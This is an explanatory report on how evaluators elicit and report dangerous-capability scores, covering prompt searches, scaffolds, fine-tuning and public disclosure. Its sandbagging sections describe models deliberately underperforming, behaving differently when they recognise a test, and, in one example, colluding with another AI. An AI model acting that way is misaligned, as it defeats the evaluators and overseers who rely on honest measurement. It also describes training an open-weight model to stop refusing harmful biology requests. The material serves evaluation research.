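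Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and checked them for a telling keyword, the forecast was off by 0.17 on average. Errors of that size may be acceptable for warning a company that a leak is likely, but they are far too large for deciding whether a model's best prompt will reach a threshold of 0.50 when the scores so far are close to it.

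An evaluator with a table of marks would also have worse data. Scores on 200 questions contain sampling noise, which inflates the top scores on which the forecast depends. Most of these forecasts avoided that noise by using probabilities calculated directly from the model. With only 20 prompts, the ten highest scores are also half of the set and can hardly represent its extreme tail.

The forecasts also require the untried prompts to come from the same source as the tried ones. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both from one generator. They didn't test what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

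Suppose that all 20 prompts in the main invented example paraphrase one instruction, and that their true scores average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.0435. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one paraphrase in 57,000 should have a true score of 0.60 or higher. But a prompt that tells the model to work through each question and check its answer might reach 0.60 on the first try. The paraphrases give no information about this prompt because none of them uses its strategy. Aali and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind in their prompt comparison, where asking for step-by-step reasoning helped far more than restructuring the standard instruction.

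To learn about other strategies, an evaluator therefore has to try some. Jones and colleagues discuss searching directly for the behaviour, by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model, as an alternative to forecasting. They warn that such a search may find cases too rare to occur in practice, or miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place. Finding rare cases is less of a problem when the concern is a determined attacker, who can also run a search.

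### Tools, scaffolds and further training

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much a model could gain from changes other than rewording the prompt. It gave versions of GPT-4 195 varied tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a question that required web browsing. In a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. The difference, 26 percentage points before rounding, came from OpenAI's post-training.

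METR then tried to improve on the released version by revising the prompts, adding tools and training a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much further once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

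The 8-point estimate could be too high or too low. METR favoured tasks that its agents could sometimes do, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. But it tried only a few techniques, couldn't fully retrain the model, and didn't focus on dangerous tasks, for which developers may have left more room for improvement. Two publicly available scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a poor choice of scaffold can hide some of a model's ability. Others estimated large gains at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* put the cost of some enhancements at less than 1% of the cost of the extra training compute needed for the same gain.

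In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. The gap falls to 14 points if attempts interrupted by a software defect are counted as failures instead of being left out. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more from planning than the weaker Claude models did.

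Some of the 28-point gap may come from tools, because the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. The gap between the highest and lowest of three scores also can't be negative, so noise alone would produce a gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. Noise is unlikely to explain 28 points, but it could explain much of the 4- and 6-point gaps for GPT-5.5.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such gain. It compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When METR resampled the results to gauge uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% with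 GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

These findings are compatible if replacing a poor scaffold helps a lot and refining a good one helps little. Results on programming tasks fit that explanation, though they don't prove it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the advantage of the best scaffolds over a basic one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then showed signs of shrinking. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% across different scaffolds, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together span a narrower range, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

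Even scaffolds with similar totals may succeed on different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 programming problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. The paper treats the 37 extra problems as ability that the best scaffold failed to bring out. Some of these were probably solved by luck, because five attempts in the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one. Like a Pass@k score, the total of 184 combines successes from separate attempts, so it doesn't show that a single scaffold could reach 184.

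Fine-tuning can reveal more of a model's abilities than a scaffold can, especially when anyone can download the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it to do biology tasks using a web browser.

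Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one test with written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the trained model scored above the human expert baseline. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training data for that skill. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help.

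Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability in biology. The training may have taught the model this greater ability rather than revealed what it could already do. The distinction matters little in practice for a downloadable model, because an attacker could do the same training. It matters more for a model that the public can reach only through a company's servers, where users can change the prompt but usually not the weights.

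### Abilities that a model withholds

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its true capabilities in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways it could arise. A developer might train a model to fool auditors, a clumsy attempt to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it, or a capable model might underperform to serve goals of its own.

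The statistical checks that work for ordinary prompts do not detect this. Suppose the invented model would score 0.80 if it weren't withholding, but scores about 0.42 under any ordinary prompt. Its score on held-out questions would also be about 0.42, with a narrow confidence interval. Both the score and the interval would be correct for the prompts tried. One would expect a small spread across prompts from a model at its limit, but also from one that withholds consistently.

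To test whether an elicitation method can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows the true ability. The researchers then try to recover that ability without the password and measure how much of the gap between the scores with and without the password they close.

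They did this for code generation, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code and the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, as well as a toy task. When the answers were long texts, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. On code criticism, the locked model never scored as high after fine-tuning as it did with the password. When a weak model wrote the demonstrations, the locked model ended up outperforming the weak model but often stayed well below its true ability, no matter how many demonstrations were used.

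Sometimes nobody can write good demonstrations, but a program can still check whether an answer is correct. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model produced too few correct solutions for the training to reinforce.

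Greenblatt and colleagues describe their models as a poor fit for judging prompt-based methods, since they did not try to make the locks resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities but only fine-tuning worked for code generation, and it recommended fine-tuning.

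*The Elicitation Game* used password-locked models and circuit-broken models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that training a circuit-broken model changes both its answers and its internal activity when the password is missing. This is meant to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

#### Prompting against a harder test

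Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which performed below their ability. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the models were made. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The prompts included worked examples and 16 different system prompts. One of the withholding models gained less from them than two harmless models did, so a large gain from prompting wasn't a reliable sign of withholding. The other model withheld ability only on a set of computer-security challenges. Its results there show how far a prompt search can fall short:

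| What the researchers did | Gain on the security challenges (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompted the model for better performance | 8 |
| Supplied the password | 13 |
| Trained the model on one correct demonstration | 35 |

Taylor and colleagues obtained the last figure after the game because the investigating team had run out of time to train on those challenges. Training on one demonstration fully recovered the withheld ability in both models.

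The 35-point gain overstates the model's hidden ability, since the password raised the score by only 13 points. Part of the 22-point excess may be selection bias, because the researchers trained for many rounds and kept the version with the largest gain on the evaluation itself. With 78 challenges, this selection might add several points by luck, but probably not 22. Most of the excess more likely came from ordinary improvement due to the demonstration.

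Training also improved some harmless models. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the investigators kept suspecting it. A rise after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was withholding anything. But when comparing a model with a danger threshold, the level it reaches matters more than why it was lower before.

Training on demonstrations works well only when they come from an area where the model is withholding ability. Training the narrowly withholding model on other tasks barely raised its score on the security challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored ability in the others, but their model had been withholding ability in all of them. Training was not very effective when they used demonstrations from an area where the model wasn't withholding. Since an evaluator doesn't know where a model might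 be withholding ability, the safest choice is to train on examples of the dangerous task itself.

#### Changing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues tried to release hidden abilities without training. *The Elicitation Game* had found that one such method, steering, failed. Steering adds a fixed push to the numbers that represent a model's internal state. Le and colleagues instead compare that state when the model answers honestly and when it withholds, and take the average difference as a direction $v$ of length one. If $h$ is the internal state and $t^*$ is its usual position along $v$ when the model is honest, they replace $h$ with

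$$h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

This removes the state's current position along $v$ and puts the honest one in its place.

On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model that the researchers examined closely, accuracy stayed low until they moved the state about 61% of the way to the honest position, then rose sharply. A smaller shift barely raises accuracy, which would explain why steering had failed. If prompts act on a lock in a similar way, their scores would show no upward trend to extrapolate from before one of them succeeded.

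The method failed on circuit-broken models and was unreliable for code generation in a general-purpose model. It also needs examples of honest behaviour, which Le and colleagues got from the password-locked models by using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. That paper instead uses prefill, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Prefill recovers part of the hidden ability, so it provides a rough example of honest behaviour.

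#### How far the results carry over

Nobody knows how closely these artificial models resemble a model that withholds ability for its own reasons. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested models released up to October 2025, found that they could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that reason about when to underperform. A model that reasons this way could do well during training and still withhold ability elsewhere, or it could avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has none to reward. However, it might also reveal that it is withholding in its written reasoning, whereas a password-locked model can underperform without reasoning about it.

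An evaluator can test the elicitation method by making a copy of the model withhold a known ability and checking whether the method recovers it. If the method fails on the copy, its failure to raise the original model's score is weak evidence about what the original can do. If it succeeds, a low score for the original is more informative, although the original may be withholding an ability in a way that is harder to undo.

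## Choosing what to report in a dangerous-capability evaluation

An evaluator who has tested the invented model might want to claim either that it can do the dangerous task, meaning it answers at least half of such questions correctly, or that it can't do the task well enough to matter. The first claim needs a lower bound above the danger threshold of 0.50, and the second needs an upper bound below it.

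With the chosen prompt, the model answered 147 of 300 fresh questions correctly, which gave 95% lower and upper bounds of 0.44 and 0.54 on its accuracy. Because 0.50 lies between these bounds, the result doesn't support a claim that the model's accuracy is above 0.50 or a claim that it is below. The first claim would have required at least 165 correct answers, and the second at most 135.

Adding questions narrows the bounds slowly. If the prompt's true score were 0.49, the evaluator would need about 6,800 questions for a typical result to have an upper bound below 0.50, and about 15,400 for an 80% chance of one. Few evaluators could pay specialists to write that many questions about one dangerous skill. An evaluator who did would have shown only that one prompt falls short by 0.01, and a slightly better prompt could make up the difference.

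One good prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but the claim that it can't covers every prompt, tool and training method an attacker might use, including those the evaluator never tried. An upper bound on one prompt's score therefore supports that claim only if the evaluator can also argue that nobody is likely to get a much higher score with another method.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. In the invented example, the evaluator could do this by writing down the thresholds of 165 and 135 before running the fresh questions, so that nobody could change them to suit the result.

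### What each error costs

If the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model is harmless, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. The mistake may be impossible to undo if people can download the model. If the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model is dangerous, the developer may delay a useful product or restrict legitimate researchers. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a correct warning.

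Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above the threshold, $C_M$ the cost of missing a dangerous model, and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Taking precautions has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and not taking them has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Precautions are therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 5%. Based on the 300 fresh questions alone, and assuming that all true scores were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the chosen prompt's true score is above 0.50 is roughly 36%. That would justify precautions even if a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm. The chance that some available method exceeds 0.50 is higher, because the 36% covers only one prompt.

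The evaluator can therefore recommend precautions without establishing either claim. This calculation also lets the evaluator report the most accurate estimate available and put the extra caution into the decision rule, where others can see how large it is.

### Comparing the figures an evaluator could report

The average-prompt score of 0.42 is the most stable figure, since adding prompts from the same source barely changes it. It also describes what a novice with one ordinary prompt might expect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance but worst-case statistics to assess risk, and for a dangerous skill the worst case is a high score.

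An attacker who copied the chosen prompt would get about 0.49, seven points above the average. A developer could also lower the average to about 0.35 by adding ten clumsy prompts that each scored 0.20, without making the model any less dangerous.

#### The observed best

The argument for reporting the observed best score, 0.52, is that it tends to be too high, which is safer than too low if missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm. An attacker may also find a better prompt than any of the 20, so some upward error helps compensate for an incomplete search.

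McCaslin and colleagues think maximum scores matter because a single dangerous reply could do serious harm, and because an unusually good run may show what the model will do consistently with a better scaffold. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases.

An invented sample report shows why a best score can be hard to interpret. A model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and scores 68.8% in its best run, which used a more academic framing. That run had seven more right answers than the average, which implies a test of about 33 questions. On such a short test, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 8.7 points, and the best of ten equally good runs would average about 60%. The actual best run scored about nine points higher than that, which could be due to the academic framing or to more luck. Testing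 that framing on new questions would help to distinguish the two.

The main objection to reporting the observed best score is that its upward error acts as a safety margin whose size nobody chose. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with the same correlations as in the main example. On average, the observed best would be about 9 points too high with 50 questions but only 1.5 points too high with 2,000. The smaller test would have the larger safety margin because it measured less accurately.

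The observed best also depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried, so comparisons over time can mislead if that number changes. In the main example, the observed best averages 0.478 with five prompts and 0.545 with 100. If an evaluator tried five prompts last year and 100 this year, a reader might think the model had improved by nearly seven points when only the search had changed. Most of that rise comes from finding better prompts. For the second invented model, whose prompts hardly differ in true score, going from five prompts to 100 raises the observed best by 3.4 points but the chosen prompt's true score by only about 0.1.

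The number of prompts tried could affect how companies apply the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code exempts a new model from independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Suppose a company tried 100 prompts on the reference model and reported the best score, 0.545. If a new model scored five percentage points higher under every prompt but the company tried only five prompts, its best score would average about 0.528. The Code has other conditions and requires a margin for measurement error, but a company that compared the best observed scores could still rank the two models in the wrong order.

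Using the same number of prompts and questions for every model would reduce this problem but not remove it. With 20 prompts and 200 questions, the highest observed score overstates the winning prompt's true score by about two points for the first invented model and four and a half for the second.

#### The score on held-out questions

The held-out score of 0.49 has no selection bias as an estimate of the chosen prompt's true score, and anyone with the prompt and similar questions can check it. Evaluators can also compare models' held-out scores fairly if they give every model the same search budget. According to the International Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score.

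A score just below 0.50 is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task, but readers may take it to mean that the model passed.

As a rule of thumb, the International Network's guide suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% held out for the final score. The guide adds that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than these percentages. With only 200 questions, this split would leave 40 to 60 for the final score, and a score of 0.49 on 50 questions would have bounds of about 0.37 and 0.61. For a decision near a threshold, the evaluator would usually need a much larger final set.

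#### The upper bound with a safety margin

To test the claim that the model can't do the task, an evaluator can use an upper bound on its score. Based on the search data, the best of the 20 prompts has a true score of at most 0.58. The evaluator can add a safety margin because better prompts, tools and further training could raise the score. If this margin were 0.08, the evaluator would compare 0.66 with the threshold.

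If the evaluator applied the margin to the chosen prompt's score on 300 fresh questions, the model could answer at most 112 correctly and still pass, compared with 135 without the margin. Google's Frontier Safety Framework similarly builds a margin into the threshold, by setting alert levels that a model should reach before the critical level.

The size of the margin is hard to choose because evaluators can't work it out from the scores. A developer in a hurry could choose a small margin, and a cautious evaluator could choose one so large that no useful model would pass.

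The Code suggests the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of evidence. An evaluator could record how far later users and researchers exceeded the scores reported for earlier models. If the largest increase in the year after reporting had been 0.08, that would be a reason to choose 0.08. A few earlier models would provide only a rough guide, especially if attackers had since gained better tools, but outsiders could at least dispute the figure.

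#### The distribution with a budget curve

An evaluator can also report every prompt's score and a curve showing how the procedure score rises with the search budget. Readers can then choose the budget that matches the attacker they have in mind. Readers who saw only the held-out score of 0.49 wouldn't know that the search had stopped while scores were still rising, or that 30 to 40 prompts would probably have raised the procedure score above 0.50.

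In the sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, the model's mean score rises from 47.3% in the standard setup to 52.6% with more scaffolding, and to 63.7% when the evaluator also allows more resources and keeps the best of five replies. Because the last step changes two things at once, readers can't tell how much each contributed. A separate row for each change would solve this.

A distribution of scores across prompts doesn't determine what a developer should do, and readers can choose whichever part of it supports their view. The raw scores contain noise, so the evaluator has to correct the spread for it or use held-out scores. The distribution also covers only the kinds of prompt that the evaluator tried.

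The evaluator should choose figures that fit each claim. The held-out score and its lower bound are the best evidence that the model can do the task. An evaluator who claims that it can't needs the upper bound, a margin and the reasons for that margin. The average score and the budget curve help readers judge how much effort an attacker would need. The best observed score is useful only when reported with the number of prompts and questions used to get it.

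### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

The reasons for a margin concern people and models as well as statistics. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines these reasons and defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure of risk, builds a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the real risk. The bounds in the invented example belong to the third step, elicitation. They don't show that someone who gets half of such questions right could cause harm.

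The first of the essay's two elicitation problems is that a human attacker might get more out of the model than the evaluator did. The developer addresses this by using a red team at least as capable as the attackers. The essay's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. If such a team can't get a dangerous result, that pool of attackers probably can't either.

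This argument depends on comparing skill and effort, so evaluators have to describe both. Someone who spends an afternoon writing 20 paraphrases doesn't represent an attacker who could spend weeks trying hundreds of prompts. Evaluators should also match the combined effort of all the attackers, because many people searching separately may find something that one careful team missed.

An evaluation result goes out of date when people publish better prompts or scaffolds. The Redwood Research essay proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, so that each result has to hold only until the next test. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw access if a later test shows the model is more dangerous than previously measured. Once people have downloaded a model, a later test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't take the model back.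 A downloadable model therefore needs a larger safety margin when it is released.

The second problem is that the model may behave differently in use than in the test. It might withhold an ability, avoid harmful tasks, or imitate a human approach when one of its own would work better. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. The essay argues that this training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance would also appear during training. The training is less likely to remove a habit of withholding abilities only on a few important tests.

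Fine-tuning on the dangerous task deals with a model's habit of withholding ability more directly, but only if the model also withholds ability on the training examples. The essay gives an example in which ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system. If the model withholds ability only on that task, training would not correct this, and the low test score would understate what the model can do.

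Checking whether a model is withholding ability conflicts with the usual advice on held-out questions. To prevent leaks, the evaluator should keep all the questions about one laboratory procedure in the same part of the data. But the check works for that procedure only if the training examples include it. One solution is to report a score from a split that keeps each procedure together, then run the check on a second split in which every procedure appears in both training and testing. The second score may be too high because the model learned something during training, but that is acceptable if the evaluator uses it only as an upper limit.

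The essay also describes signs of withholding that an evaluator could look for in existing results. A model may score well below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy questions while answering harder ones correctly. Neither sign is conclusive, since some abilities improve unpredictably.

When the essay appeared, its author thought that models couldn't yet withhold abilities selectively in this way. Evaluators can't assume the same of stronger models without testing them. The International Network also warns that a model may change its behaviour when something in the prompt suggests a test. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't rule out that it has done so just by reading its replies.

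The essay's argument is most useful as a list of assumptions for the evaluator to defend. A low score is good evidence that the risk is limited if the red team is stronger than the expected attackers, elicitation recovers abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in similar models, and the evaluator repeats the test often enough. In the main invented example, the evaluator has met none of these conditions, so even a score much lower than 0.49 wouldn't justify a strong claim that the model lacks the capability.

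### What current guidance requires

The UK's AI Security Institute asks its researchers to choose a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leakage and use a consistent format for results. They also report methods that didn't improve performance, to prevent duplicated work and refine the institute's approach. These negative results are also evidence when a report claims that a model can't do something. Readers have much more reason to think that a score is near the model's limit if a team tried ten promising methods and none helped than if it tried only one.

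The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who may differ in technical skill, the subject knowledge needed to write prompts and judge replies, and access to computing power. An evaluator could use these three factors to set a search budget. For example, a novice might get 20 simple prompts and no way of recognising a wrong answer, while a well-funded group might get specialists, tools and fine-tuning.

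The EU's Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, as well as the tools and scaffolds the company expects people to use with the model. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin must allow for under-elicitation.

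These provisions let the company choose whether to report the average, the best score or another summary, but they require evaluations to be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The Code's examples of how to show this include large enough samples, statistical power, separate training and test data, and repeated runs with prompts of different strengths. A company that reported the best observed score without checking it on fresh questions would find it hard to meet that standard.

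Companies have to describe the results, scoring and elicitation in a report to the EU's AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a faulty scorer or a misleading instruction, but they are far too few to estimate the spread across 20 prompts. The AI Office can ask for more. The public may see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

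In January 2026, the US agency NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks and asked for comments until the end of March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

The International Network builds on that draft with more detail on elicitation. It says evaluators should record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they tried and rejected. They should always score models in the same way, but may give each model a different prompt if they want to know what it can do. An evaluator can therefore make a comparison fair by giving each model the same search budget instead of the same prompt.

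### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. It found relevant information for three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for the other five, including Grok-4 and Llama 4.

Several of the disclosed results came from tests that allowed repeated attempts, so they weren't simply averages or best-prompt scores. Anthropic reported results for five attempts on long virology tasks, OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts on hacking challenges, and Google allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 41% with five attempts, 72% with 12 and over 99% with 50. To interpret such a score,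 readers need to know the number of attempts and whether an attacker could recognise the successful one.

All three companies described some work on prompts, in varying detail. Anthropic revised prompts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests after analysing failures. Google used open-ended prompts and conversations with several turns. OpenAI listed prompting, scaffolding and special training as methods it used where relevant, but didn't say which evaluations used each one.

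The comparison doesn't report the number of prompts for any of the three models, or whether the companies kept separate questions for the final score. Both matter for Anthropic's method, because a description like "iterative prompting" could mean that the company studied failures on the scored questions or on others.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a score of 0.81 on a virology task with a cut-off of 0.80. To judge whether the model's ability really exceeds the cut-off, readers would need an uncertainty interval for the score, the number of prompts tried and how the company chose between them.

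Public reports of AI evaluations in general often leave out information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as sampling temperature and maximum reply length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

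Both the developer and an outside group had published results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' entries included 16.6% of them on average. These figures come from leaderboards, papers and other public sources, so they don't measure the quality of dangerous-capability reports in particular, and they don't cover prompt searches. But readers who don't even know the sampling temperature can hardly tell whether a high score came from a better prompt.

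Independent checks are also rare. According to Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of these differences may be sampling noise, which the threshold doesn't account for, and others may come from different prompts or settings. Nobody can tell which are which unless the organisations report how they ran their tests.

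### A model report for the invented example

A useful report can be short if it gives the number of tries as well as the results. The following report is invented, as are the details of scoring and decision-making that it adds to the earlier example.

| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 of questions answered correctly. |
| Decision rule | Safeguards apply unless the upper bound for the best of the 20 prompts, plus a margin of 0.08, is below 0.50. The evaluator set this rule before testing. |
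| Model | A dated, helpful-only version of the model for release. It refused no questions. |
| Questions | 200 for choosing a prompt and 300 fresh ones for the final score. Each concerns a different procedure. |
| Scoring | A second language model compares each reply with a stored answer. Specialists agreed with it on 97 of 100 replies. |
| Prompt search | 20 paraphrases, all written before testing began. The evaluator ran each prompt once on all 200 questions and left out no results. |
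| Search results | Average 0.42, standard deviation 0.05, observed best 0.52. About 76% of the variance between prompts is real. |
| Final score | 147 of 300, or 0.49, with one-sided 95% bounds of 0.44 and 0.54 for the chosen prompt. |
| True best of the 20 | At least 0.44, from the fresh questions, and at most 0.58, from the search. The evaluator chose these sources in advance. |
| Search budget | The estimated procedure score is 0.464 for five prompts, 0.478 for ten and 0.491 for 20. It would be 0.515 for 100 if further prompts came from the same source. |
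| Methods not tried | Tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and checks for withheld ability. |
| Reason for the margin | The largest later improvement on the evaluator's scores for earlier models was 0.08. |
| Conclusion | The results don't show that the model reaches 0.50, and they don't rule it out. Safeguards apply because 0.58 + 0.08 is above 0.50. |
| Next test | Within six months, or sooner if someone publishes a substantially better method. |

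To check this report, an outside reader needs:

- the text of all 20 prompts, and the rules for writing them;
- the 4,000 marks from the search and the 300 from the final test, with labels for the prompts and questions;
- the model version, sampling settings, reply limits and version of the test software;
- the scorer's instructions and the specialists' marks;
- a random sample of full replies, including wrong ones;
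- a dated record showing when the evaluator fixed the prompts, the decision rule and the final choice.

Some of this material could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave sensitive details out of public reports, show those details to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The marks needn't be secret, because a table of ones and zeros contains no laboratory instructions. A reader could use the marks alone to recalculate the average, the spread, the share of noise and both sets of bounds.

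Readers can't tell from the marks whether the evaluator tried another 80 prompts and left them out. They have to rely on the dated record, preferably one that an outsider received before testing began. Someone with access to the model can also test the reported 0.49 directly by running the chosen prompt on new questions, even if the original search records are incomplete.
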